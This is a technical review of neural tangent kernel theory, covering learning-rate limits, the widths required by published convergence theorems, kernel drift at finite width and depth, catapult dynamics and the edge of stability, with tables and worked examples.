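A learning rate is meaningful only relative to the loss and the scale of the weights. Du and colleagues sum the loss over the n examples, while many other papers average it. Averaging divides every gradient by n, so a learning rate n times larger produces exactly the same training path. With an averaged loss, the limit rises from 1.6 to 1,600 for the random inputs and from 0.012 to 12 for the inputs that share a direction. The limit for the inputs that share a direction also no longer depends on n.

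The learning rate limit does not depend on the width m in the neural tangent parameterisation, but it falls as 1/m in the standard one because the kernel grows with the width. Multiplying a standard learning rate by m makes it comparable to one in the neural tangent parameterisation.

Lee and colleagues also ran their experiment with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons in the standard parameterisation. The network again followed its linearised model closely, at a learning rate of 0.005/2048, or about 0.0000024, compared with 0.01 in the neural tangent parameterisation. The two rates differ by a factor of about 4,000, which is twice the width.

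Both conversions apply to the theorem in Zou and Gu's *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They average the loss, give the hidden weights a variance of 2/m and omit the factor 1/√m on the output. For a network with L hidden layers and one output, their learning rate is of order 1/(L²m), which appears to vanish in wide networks. For a single hidden layer, multiplying by m for the weights and dividing by n for the average gives about 1/n in the units of Du and colleagues, up to dimension-dependent factors. Since λ_max is at most n/2, the limit 2/λ_max is at least 4/n. Zou and Gu's learning rate is therefore close to the true limit for the least favourable data, and much larger than λ_min/n².

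### Widths and learning rates in the published theorems

Theorists have greatly reduced the required width since 2018, partly through better proofs and partly by changing the loss, the network or the assumptions about the data. The table lists the main results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. In it, φ is the smallest distance between two inputs, γ is a margin defined below, and ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the input matrix.

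Some rows come from comparisons in later papers. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists the results of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and of Zou and colleagues, both for deep ReLU networks. Zou and Gu report the width that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need for two layers. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (He, 2022) gives the corresponding learning rate, and also covers Song and Yang's learning rate and Nguyen's theorem. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the width that Ji and Telgarsky need for the logistic loss.

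| Theorem | Network and loss | Sufficient width m | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU, summed square loss | n⁶/(λ_min⁴δ³) | λ_min/n² |
| Wu and colleagues | Same | Same | 1/λ_max |
| Song and Yang | Same | n⁴/λ_min⁴ | λ_min/n² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two layers, ReLU, square loss | n‖X‖⁶/λ_min⁴ | 1/‖X‖² |
| He | Two layers, ReLU, at least as many input coordinates as examples, X far from singular | n³, times factors for the data | 1/n^(3/2), times factors for the data |
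| Zou and colleagues | Deep, ReLU, classification | n²⁶L³⁸ | 1/(n³L⁹m) |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 1/(n⁴L²m) |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU, averaged square loss | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 1/(L²m) |
| Noy and colleagues | Deep, with activation patterns fixed in advance | n²L | 1/(n⁴L³) |
| Gulcu | Deep residual network, smooth activation, J of full rank | n | 1/β² |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU, conditions on inputs and initial weights | n | Not in the comparison |
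| Ji and Telgarsky | Two layers, ReLU, logistic loss, margin γ | 1/γ⁸ | Not in the comparison |
| Li and colleagues | Deep, ReLU, logistic loss, margin γ | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | 1/L |

Several papers report learning rates that look much smaller than they are because they substitute the required width for m. Noy and colleagues list the learning rate of Allen-Zhu and colleagues as 1/(n²⁸L¹⁴), ignoring logarithms. This is 1/(n⁴L²) divided by the width, n²⁴L¹². Their entry for Zou and Gu, 1/(n⁸L¹⁴), is 1/L² divided by the width, n⁸L¹², which agrees with the original theorem. Most of the smallness comes from dividing by the width, which reflects the units of the weights, so a proof that needs less width automatically seems to allow a larger learning rate.

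Noy and colleagues use a network in which a second set of random weights, which training never changes, determines in advance which neurons are active on each example. Because no neuron can switch during training, their proof does not need to count switches, and a width of order n²L is enough. They also show how to convert the trained network into an ordinary ReLU network with the same outputs on the training examples. The first and last layers of their network stay fixed too, and the weights in these layers do not shrink as the network widens. The tangent kernel therefore grows as m², where m is the width, and the largest stable learning rate falls as 1/m². At the width n²L, their learning rate of 1/(n⁴L³) equals 1/(Lm²).

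The linear-width results also rely on changes to the setting. Gulcu's proof uses a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input, and assumes that J has full rank. According to He, Nguyen's theorem needs sub-Gaussian (thin-tailed) inputs and a complicated condition on the initial weights.

The published comparisons also contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of steps is of order (λ_max/λ_min) log(1/ε), which is at most (n/λ_min) log(1/ε). Zou and Gu give the factor in front of the logarithm as n/λ_min in their text but n/λ_min² in their table, and He's table also has n/λ_min². For the 1,000 random inputs, this factor is 5 in Wu and colleagues' theorem, 4,000 in Zou and Gu's text and 16,000 in the two tables. Noy and colleagues combine two theorems by Du and co-authors in one row. The width and learning rate come from the theorem on two-layer ReLU networks,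 while the remarks about smooth activation functions and the effect of depth come from a separate theorem on deep networks.

Even correct entries can rank differently on different data. Zou and Gu compare two-layer results by replacing λ_min with φ/n², a lower bound that holds for any inputs. The width of Du and colleagues then becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴, and that of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi becomes n⁹‖X‖⁶/φ⁴, so Zou and Gu's n⁸/φ⁴ is the smallest. For the random inputs, however, φ/n² is about one in a million, while the true λ_min is 0.25. With the true value, and with ‖X‖² equal to about 4, the order reverses:

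- Oymak and Soltanolkotabi: about 1.6 × 10⁷ neurons
- Song and Yang: about 2.6 × 10¹⁴
- Du and colleagues: about 2.6 × 10²⁰
- Zou and Gu: more than 10²³

### Widths that do not grow with the data

The widths required by Ji and Telgarsky and by Li and colleagues contain no power of n. Both results are for classification with labels of +1 and −1 and use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). This loss is small when the output has the right sign and is large in magnitude, so the network never has to match an exact number.

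Both also assume that the data have a margin γ, meaning that some linear classifier on the fixed features of the linearised model, with coefficients of unit length, gives every training example an output of at least γ on the correct side.

Li and colleagues do not track the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. They choose any reference setting of the weights, W*, and define

F = 3ηT × (training loss at W*) + ‖W(0) − W*‖²,

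where T is the number of steps. If the width is at least of order L¹⁶F⁴, up to logarithmic factors, then each step changes the squared distance to W* by at most −η times the current loss plus 3η times the loss at W*. Adding this up over T steps shows that the weights never move further than √F from W* and that the average loss is at most F/(ηT). The learning rate enters the width condition only through ηT, the total training time.

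With a margin of γ, a reference setting with a loss of about 1/T exists at a distance of roughly log(T)/γ from the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, F is then of order 1/γ² and the required width is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸. For a fixed margin and depth, this width grows only logarithmically with n. Chen and colleagues earlier needed a width of order L²²/γ⁸. The guarantee for the training loss is weaker than for the square loss, because the bound falls as 1/(γ²T) rather than exponentially.

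The learning rate in this theorem can be as large as 1/(20L) for any reference setting, and up to 4/(5L) if the reference setting classifies the examples confidently enough. This limit does not shrink with the width, because Li and colleagues put a factor of √(2/m) in front of each layer, as in the neural tangent parameterisation. It does not shrink with n either, because they average the loss.

If the labels are random, the required width again grows as a power of n. In the two-layer network, each example's feature vector has a squared length of 1/2. When the labels are random signs, the sum of the n feature vectors, each multiplied by its label, has a length of about √(n/2). For any unit-length classifier, the average of the label times the output is at most this length divided by n, or 1/√(2n). The margin γ cannot exceed that average, so 1/γ⁸ is at least about 16n⁴, the same power of n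 as in Song and Yang's requirement for the square loss. For 1,000 examples, that is 1.6 × 10¹³ neurons.

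## What happens when the network is narrower than the theorems require?

No one can build a layer of 10¹³ neurons, so practical networks are narrower than nearly all of these theorems require. Below the required width, three different things can happen: the theorem can stop applying, the tangent kernel can start to change substantially during training, and gradient descent can fail to reach zero training loss. The width conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a narrower network may still have a nearly fixed kernel. Even if its kernel changes, it may still fit its data.

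In the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, a network with 512 hidden neurons fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly. For that many images, the n⁶ in the theorem of Du and colleagues is 1.6 × 10²⁸. Li and colleagues describe a result with a milder condition, which guarantees convergence once the square root of the number of weights exceeds the number of examples. The network would still need more than 2.5 billion weights to meet it, about 2,000 times as many as it had.

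### How far the kernel moves

In the two-layer network, the kernel is an average over m neurons. Training moves each neuron by an amount of order 1/√m, so if the activation function is smooth, each neuron's contribution to the kernel also changes by about 1/√m. Most of these changes cancel, because the direction in which a neuron moves depends on the sign of its output weight, which is random. An average of m terms of size 1/√m with random signs is about (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1/m, so the kernel changes by about 1/m. The earliest bounds allowed for all the contributions changing in the same direction, which would change the kernel by about 1/√m.

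Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, extend this count to deep networks. They write the kernel's rate of change, averaged over random initialisations, as a product of derivatives of the network's output, and they give a rule for how such averages shrink with width. Link two factors of the product if a sum over the weights joins them, and count the linked groups. The average is then at most of order mˢ, where

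s = (groups with an even number of factors) + ½ (groups with an odd number of factors) − ½ (all factors).

The kernel's rate of change has four factors. Three form one group and the fourth, the network's output, is a group by itself, so s = 0 + 1 − 2 = −1.

Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the rule for networks with linear activations, for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. For other networks it is a conjecture that they tested numerically. With three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaged over 1,000 initialisations at each width, the fitted exponents were −0.98 for linear, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh activations. The rule gives the power of m but not the constant in front of it.

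Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved the 1/m rate for smooth activations at any fixed depth. The kernel is an array indexed by two examples. Its rate of change depends on an array indexed by three examples, whose own rate of change depends on an array indexed by four, and so on without end. The three-index array starts at order 1/m and grows at a rate that depends on the four-index array, which is also of order 1/m. So at time t the kernel changes at a rate of at most about (1 + t)/m, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers training times up to nearly √m.

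Because of this slower drift, a convergence proof needs less width. Huang and Yau require a width of order (n/λ_min)³, up to logarithmic factors, whereas an earlier theorem for deep networks required a fourth power. The logarithmic factors depend on the target loss, so the required width again grows as the target shrinks, though very slowly. Huang and Yau treat depth as a constant, and Noy and colleagues report that the factor this hides is exponential in depth.

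The random initial weights shift the kernel from its infinite-width limit by an amount of order 1/√m, which is more than the kernel changes during training. At a width of m = 10,000, ignoring constants, the initial shift is about 1% and the change during training is about 0.01%. The kernel can therefore stay close to its initial value throughout training while still differing noticeably from the infinite-width kernel.

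### Why depth makes it worse

These estimates hold the depth fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow, for fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of m neurons. Each diagonal entry of the kernel is the squared length of the gradient on one input. The mean of the entry's square, divided by the square of its mean, is of order exp(5L/m). This ratio would be 1 if the entry were the same for every random draw of the initial weights.

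The exponential arises because randomness compounds from layer to layer. With the usual initialisation for ReLU networks, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the mean square of the product is (1 + 5/m)ᴸ, which is close to exp(5L/m). The product therefore becomes more variable as the ratio of depth to width, L/m, increases.

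Hanin and Nica leave the constants open. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, computed the ratio exactly in the limit where L and m grow together. If the input has far fewer coordinates than a layer has neurons, and r = L/m, their formula becomes

(e^(5r)/2r) × (1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/4r).

The table converts this ratio into the standard deviation of the kernel entry across random initialisations.

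| L/m | Example | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 layers of 2,000 neurons | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 100 layers of 1,000 neurons | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 500 layers of 1,000 neurons | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons | 7.4 |

Depth also makes the kernel change more during training. For an input of length 1 with d coordinates, Hanin and Nica show that the first step of gradient descent on that input changes the kernel entry, relative to its mean and per unit of learning rate, by an amount of order (L²/(md)) exp(5L/m). Mufan Li notes in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* that the kernel is a sum over layers and so grows in proportion to L, which means a stable learning rate has to shrink as 1/L. This reduces the factor L²/m to L/m. Li also points out that Hanin and Nica's result covers only one example and one training step.

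The kernel's behaviour also depends on the initial variance of the weights. Suppose each weight starts with variance σ² divided by the number of inputs to its layer. For ReLU networks, the critical value is σ² = 2. Gradients shrink with depth below this value (the ordered regime) and grow with depth above it (the chaotic regime). Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that the kernel's randomness grows exponentially with L/m at the critical value and in the chaotic regime but vanishes in the ordered regime. They conclude that the kernel of a deep network can stay nearly constant during training only in the ordered regime.

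### Moving kernels and failed training

In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel's initial randomness, its movement and the success of training in the same networks. They trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer (the counterpart of width) to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. They also trained fully connected networks with matching numbers of inputs per neuron, and used tanh activations throughout. They set the learning rate for each random initialisation to 1/λ_max, half the upper limit for the linearised model, and stopped training at a mean squared error of 0.1 or after 100,000 steps.

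They measured the kernel's movement during training as one minus the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrices before and after. This rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to width in all three regimes. In the ordered regime, the initial kernel hardly varied between random draws, but it still rotated during training. At 256 channels, the rotation grew tenfold with depth while the variation between initial kernels barely changed.

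Every network with critical or chaotic initialisation reached the target error, including those with 32 layers and only 16 channels. The convolutional networks needed fewer steps as the ratio of depth to width rose. All the failures were in the ordered regime, where the deepest networks made almost no progress and the widest and shallowest convolutional networks ran out of steps. Matveev and colleagues attribute the failure of the deepest networks to a poorly conditioned kernel, with λ_max far above λ_min, rather than to narrowness or a moving kernel.

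Hanin and Nica, by contrast, conclude from earlier work that training deep ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless L/m is fairly small. The choice of learning rate may explain part of the difference. When the kernel varies greatly between random draws, so does λ_max, and a learning rate that suits one draw may be too large for another. Matveev and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring λ_max for every network. Their results cover one easy task, and the target error was low but not zero.

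### Kernel predictions at practical widths

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked how wide a network must be before the predictions of kernel theory hold. They first tested a convergence theorem for natural gradient descent, a method that rescales each step according to the local geometry of the network. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, λ_min, to be positive. It also requires the matrix of gradients J to change by at most one sixth of its smallest singular value at any weights within a distance 3‖e(0)‖/√λ_min of the start. To check the second condition, Wenger and colleagues moved the weights that distance in random directions and measured how much J changed.

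For a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500. But J changed too much to meet the second condition at every width tested, up to 10 million. Fully connected networks with three and five layers also failed this condition. The most realistic case was a ten-layer WideResNet, a residual convolutional network with extra channels, on 400 CIFAR-10 images. Its smallest eigenvalue was positive even at small widths, but the change in J exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude at every width that was feasible to test, and adding images increased the excess.

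Even 10 million neurons is far below the width the theorem requires, so the two-layer result does not contradict it. The 16 inputs lie on a quarter of a circle, so the closest two are typically about 0.006 radians apart, which makes λ_min at most about 0.001. The required width is of order n⁴/(λ_min⁴δ³), which is more than 10¹⁹ for a failure probability δ of 0.1, ignoring constants. Under the theory, the change in J may also shrink as slowly as m^(−1/6), and at that rate halving it takes 64 times the width. The test shows that the sufficient condition fails at widths people can build, but it does not show that training fails there. The random directions may also move the weights to places that training would never reach.

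Wenger and colleagues tested a prediction drawn from kernel theory, that a network trained on a sequence of tasks should forget little of the earlier ones if its weights barely move. In two-layer networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, the relative movement of the weights approached zero as the width grew, and forgetting fell. In ten-layer WideResNets trained to convergence on image tasks, the weights still moved a long way at widths beyond those in common use, and forgetting did not fall. The experiments also differed in learning rate, which was 0.0001 for the two-layer networks and 0.1 for the WideResNets.

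The other test involved an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. Kernel theory gives a formula for how much the algorithm should explore uncertain options. With that formula, the algorithm explored almost all the time and often did no better than random choice. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant amount of exploration worked best.

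Wenger and colleagues found no width at which the WideResNets behaved as the theory predicts. They note that still wider networks, perhaps with a different parameterisation, might be easier to describe.

### Is there a threshold at n²L?

Noy and colleagues tested their own width condition, n²L. They generated 100 random inputs with 200 coordinates and labels from a complicated formula, then trained four-layer networks of width m = (n²L)ᵖ for several values of p, as well as one of width nL. At p = 1, a width of 40,000, all five runs reached zero loss, both for the networks with fixed activation patterns that their theorem covers and for ordinary ReLU networks. No run at a smaller width reached zero loss. Noy and colleagues take this as some support for their bound being tight.

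The result depends on the learning rate and the length of training. The paper acknowledges that far smaller learning rates, such as 10⁻²⁰, might allow narrower networks to converge, although training would take impractically long. In the paper's parameterisation, the kernel also grows as the square of the width, so at a width of 400 it is about 10,000 times smaller than at 40,000. At the same learning rate, the narrow network would need about 10,000 times as many steps to make the same progress, so a run that stopped early could look like a failure to converge when it was only slow.

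The experiment also cannot confirm the bound's n²L scaling, because it used only one value of n and one of L. To find the exponent of n, one would have to measure the smallest sufficient width for several numbers of examples, tuning the learning rate at each width.

Other runs by Noy and colleagues are evidence against a general threshold. A six-layer network with fixed activation patterns and a width of 10,000 reached a loss of 0.02 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, although n²L is 1.5 × 10¹⁰, about 1.5 million times the width. An ordinary ReLU network of the same size only reached a loss of 0.48, but they suggest a better learning rate schedule might lower it.

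*From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) gives clearer evidence that the learning rate matters. It trained networks of several widths on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, using 250 epochs of full-batch gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.001, networks with widths from 128 to 512 stayed close to their starting weights. A network of width 1,024 left the lazy regime but reached a similar final loss. Halving its learning rate returned it to the lazy regime. This matches the 1/m rule for the standard parameterisation, under which widening a network at a fixed learning rate can take it out of the lazy regime.

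### Are unrealistic widths a fair objection?

One can defend the theorems as proofs that convergence is possible, which were never meant to predict usable widths. Golikov and colleagues stress that convergence on a non-convex loss is not a trivial result. Huang and Yau acknowledge that practical networks train well at much smaller sizes than the theory requires. Zhu says the computer-checked theorem has limited practical reach and presents the work mainly as a verification of the argument.

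This answers the complaint about the numbers well, because a possibility proof needs only some finite width. But the stronger claim that the proof explains why ordinary networks train also requires its mechanism, a nearly fixed kernel, to operate in those networks.

Wide, shallow, fully connected networks often behave as the theorems predict even when they are narrower than the theorems require. In experiments by Matveev and colleagues, at widths of no more than 2,304 neurons, the kernels of such networks stayed nearly constant at critical and chaotic initialisation when the ratio of depth to width was small. For these networks, the proof plausibly identifies the right mechanism but overstates the width needed.

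Convolutional networks fit the proof less well. Even at small ratios of depth to width, their kernels changed by about as much as their initial size. Most of this change was in overall scale, with little rotation. If a kernel only grows or shrinks, the errors follow the same path as in the linearised model at a different speed, so the kernel theory still partly describes training. At larger ratios the kernels also rotated substantially, yet the networks with critical or chaotic initialisation still reached the target error, so a proof that relies on a fixed kernel cannot explain their success.

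## What happens when the learning rate is above the limit?

The linearised model diverges at learning rates above 2/λ_max, but many real networks train well at such rates. Their loss rises for a few steps, the tangent kernel shrinks until the learning rate is below the limit, and the loss then falls to a low value. Other networks start below the limit, reach it as their sharpness rises during training, and keep learning there.

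### A network simple enough to solve

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed a network whose training one can follow exactly. It has one hidden layer, no activation function and a single input coordinate, and both layers train. The training set is one example, x = 1, with label 0. Let w be the vector of the m hidden weights and a the vector of the m output weights. The output on the example is

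f = (a · w)/√m,

the loss is f²/2, and the tangent kernel is a single number,

λ = (‖a‖² + ‖w‖²)/m.

The gradient of the loss is fa/√m for the hidden weights and fw/√m for the output weights, so one step of gradient descent gives

w′ = w − (ηf/√m) a and a′ = a − (ηf/√m) w.

Multiplying out a′ · w′ and ‖a′‖² + ‖w′‖², and replacing a · w by √m f, gives the new output and the new kernel:

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/m)

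λ′ = λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

Both equations are exact at any width. At the start, f and λ are of order 1, so the terms containing f²/m are very small and the first step multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλ. What happens next depends on the starting value of ηλ.

- Below 2, the output shrinks to zero while the kernel changes by only about 1/m, which is lazy training.
- Between 2 and 4, the output flips sign and grows at each step. Once f² is comparable with m, the kernel starts to fall quickly, because ηλ − 4 is negative. When λ has dropped far enough below 2/η, the output shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult.
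- Above 4, ηλ − 4 is positive, so the kernel grows along with the output and training diverges.

If ηλ starts below 4, the output f converges to zero rather than diverging. Each step lowers λ by (ηf²/m)(4 − ηλ), so ηλ stays below 4 and each reduction is at least (ηf²/m)(4 − ηλ(0)), where λ(0) is the starting value. Since λ is a sum of squares and cannot go below zero, the reductions total at most λ(0). The sum of f² over all steps is therefore at most mλ(0)/(η(4 − ηλ(0))), which is finite, so f must go to zero. When f is small, each step multiplies it by almost exactly 1 − ηλ, so apart from rare coincidences f can go to zero only if λ ends up no higher than 2/η.

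### A worked example

This example uses a width of m = 100, a learning rate of η = 1, and starting values of λ = 3 and f = 1. This gives ηλ = 3, which is in the middle of the catapult range. The last column shows the output of an infinitely wide network with the same starting values.

| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Loss f²/2 | Output at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
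| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 | −8 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 | 16 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.8 | −32 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 64 |

For three steps the two networks behave much alike, and judging by the loss alone, training appears to have failed. By step 4 the finite network's loss is 83 times its starting value. Its kernel then drops from 2.20 to 0.71 in a single step, below the threshold of 2, and its output begins to shrink steadily, whereas the infinitely wide network's output keeps doubling for ever. The finite network's kernel levels off at about 0.18, far lower than stability requires, because the large output keeps pushing the kernel down after it has crossed the threshold.

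In a wider network, the output must grow larger before the kernel changes much. The output grows by a factor of about ηλ − 1 per step, so it takes about ln(√m)/ln(ηλ − 1) steps to reach √m, where m is the width. For a growth factor of 2, this is 3.3 steps at a width of 100 and 6.6 at a width of 10,000. The peak loss grows roughly in proportion to m, so a wider network has a higher spike that arrives only slightly later. Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the whole episode to fit within the first 100 steps or so in practical networks.

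### Why the infinite-width theory misses the recovery

Both terms that allow the network to recover contain the factor f²/m. If the width goes to infinity while the number of steps is fixed, f stays bounded over those steps, both terms vanish, and the equations reduce to the linearised model, f′ = (1 − ηλ)f with constant λ. At any fixed width, however, f² eventually reaches the order of m if training continues, and the terms are no longer negligible. The recovery survives in an infinite-width limit in which the number of steps grows with log m.

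Corrections to the infinite-width theory do not help either. The expansions of Dyer and Gur-Ari and of Huang and Yau add terms of order 1/m, 1/m² and so on, and they work well while the output f is of ordinary size. During a catapult, f grows enough to cancel the powers of 1/m, so all the terms become comparable in size and no finite number of them describes the training.

After the catapult, the network becomes nearly linear again around its new weights. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this with a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 MNIST images. They linearised it once at the start and once after ten steps. The model linearised after ten steps matched the accuracy of the real network at learning rates up to 4/λ_max, with λ_max taken from the initial kernel. Linearised models can therefore still be useful at large learning rates, but the network has to be linearised after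 the catapult.

### Catapults in other models

The catapult does not depend on the absence of an activation function. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) obtained it, over the same range from 2/λ to 4/λ, in models that are quadratic in their weights. The two-layer linear network is one of these. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, proved it for a wider class of quadratic models and for two-layer networks whose activation function is made of two straight pieces, trained on a single example with label 0. They followed the squared length of the whole weight vector, which changes in each step by

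ηf²(ηλ − 4).

In the linear network this length is mλ, so the rule is the kernel update above multiplied by m. While ηλ stays below 4, the weight vector can only get shorter, so the weights and therefore the loss stay bounded.

This argument gives only a sufficient condition. For ReLU networks, Meltzer and Liu proved convergence at learning rates up to 4/λ, but in experiments these networks train at rates up to about 12/λ. Above 4/λ the weights lengthen during training, sometimes to more than their initial length, and the loss still falls. Meltzer and Liu found that the neurons' activations became sparser as the learning rate rose. They suspect this sparsity is why networks trained at these rates still do well on new data, but they have no proof.

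In practice, engineers compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the theory to SGD for shallow networks in the neural tangent parameterisation. For a certain range of starting kernel values, a large spike in the loss is guaranteed. Random batches could also lower the kernel gradually, without a spike, but a large reduction of that kind is exponentially unlikely.

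Loss spikes also occur in the training of large language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates the catapult mechanism with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The minima form a curve, and the valley around it narrows away from the point w₁ = w₂ = 1. When gradient descent starts in a steep part of the valley with η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below 2/η = 2.11. Whether the spikes in large training runs are catapults of this kind is an open question.

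### Usable learning rates in real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether the three ranges hold for ordinary deep networks, trained with SGD and a squared loss averaged over the examples. They measured λ_max at initialisation and then trained at many learning rates. The kernel's largest eigenvalue behaved much as predicted in a ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, and in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below 2/λ_max, this eigenvalue did not depend on the learning rate. Between 2/λ_max and 4/λ_max, it fell below 2/η, although in the WideResNet it rose first. The loss went up and came back down in fewer than ten steps.

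ReLU networks of several architectures trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ_max, three times the maximum predicted by the solvable model, and diverged above that. The constant in this limit depended strongly on the activation function and only weakly on anything else. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may have a separate way of reducing curvature.

Test accuracy usually peaked inside the catapult range. The one-hidden-layer network trained on 512 MNIST images was most accurate at a learning rate close to 12/λ_max. A convolutional network and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for a fixed number of steps were also most accurate above 2/λ_max, close to the maximum learning rate. Their accuracy dropped sharply beyond that maximum.

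A fixed number of steps favours large learning rates, because a network trained with tiny steps may not have made much progress by the end. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with η times the number of steps held constant, and lowered all the learning rates to the same small value at the end. The WideResNet still did best above 2/λ_max. The convolutional network did equally well at every rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with the final curvature. So large rates never reduced accuracy within the usable range, but only some of the experiments support the claim that they help by leading to flatter minima.

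The catapult raises the largest usable learning rate by a constant factor at every width, so it does not change how that rate scales with the width m. In the standard parameterisation, the largest rate still falls as 1/m, which *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) confirmed in simulations. Something other than the catapult must therefore explain why larger rates succeed in that parameterisation.

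### The edge of stability

A learning rate that is safe at initialisation can become too large later in training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training many networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example in every step. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η, a trend they call progressive sharpening. When it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and stayed at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. They call this regime the edge of stability.

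In one run, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness climbed to 2/0.01 = 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction of the loss. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. A quadratic loss would have diverged, but here the loss went back to falling unevenly.

The sharpness seems to be held back from rising the whole time it stays at the threshold. In another run, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues let the network settle at the edge with η = 2/200 and then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold.

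Small learning rates avoid the edge but require many more steps. For a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. That rate is about half the limit at initialisation, 2/6.3 = 0.32, so training did not need a catapult at the start. The limit fell to the learning rate during training as the sharpness rose.

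These runs conflict with the convergence theorems in two ways. The proof by Du and colleagues requires the squared error to fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step, which does not happen at the edge of stability. The proof also requires a nearly constant kernel. For a squared loss, the sharpness approaches the kernel's largest eigenvalue (divided by n if the loss is an average) as the errors shrink, so if the sharpness grows several hundredfold, the kernel must have changed a great deal. Greater width reduces the conflict. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, as well as in shallower ones and on easier tasks.

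There is no general explanation for why the sharpness rises, but according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if it would stabilise above its initial value and the effective learning rate leaves room for an increase.

### How the oscillations lower the sharpness

A two-weight example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows why the weights do not fly apart. The loss is

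L = ½(w₂ + w₁)w₁² − ε(w₁ + w₂),

with ε = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.3. It describes a valley whose floor runs along w₁ = 0 and slopes gently towards larger w₂. The curvature across the valley is w₂, so the valley narrows as the weights move down it, and the threshold is w₂ = 2/0.3 = 6.67.

The derivative of L with respect to w₂ is ½w₁² − ε. While w₁ is close to zero, each step raises w₂ by about ηε = 0.003, which is progressive sharpening. When w₂ passes 6.67, w₁ grows in size while alternating in sign. Once the oscillation is large enough, the ½w₁² term pushes w₂ back down. When w₂ falls below 6.67, the oscillation dies away and w₂ can rise again. The two effects balance when w₁² = 2ε, so w₁ alternates between about 0.14 and −0.14.

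Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that any loss with three derivatives behaves this way when a single eigenvalue is at the threshold. Let S be the sharpness and q the eigenvector that goes with it. If the weights are displaced by a distance z along q, the gradient is approximately

∇L + zSq + ½z²∇S.

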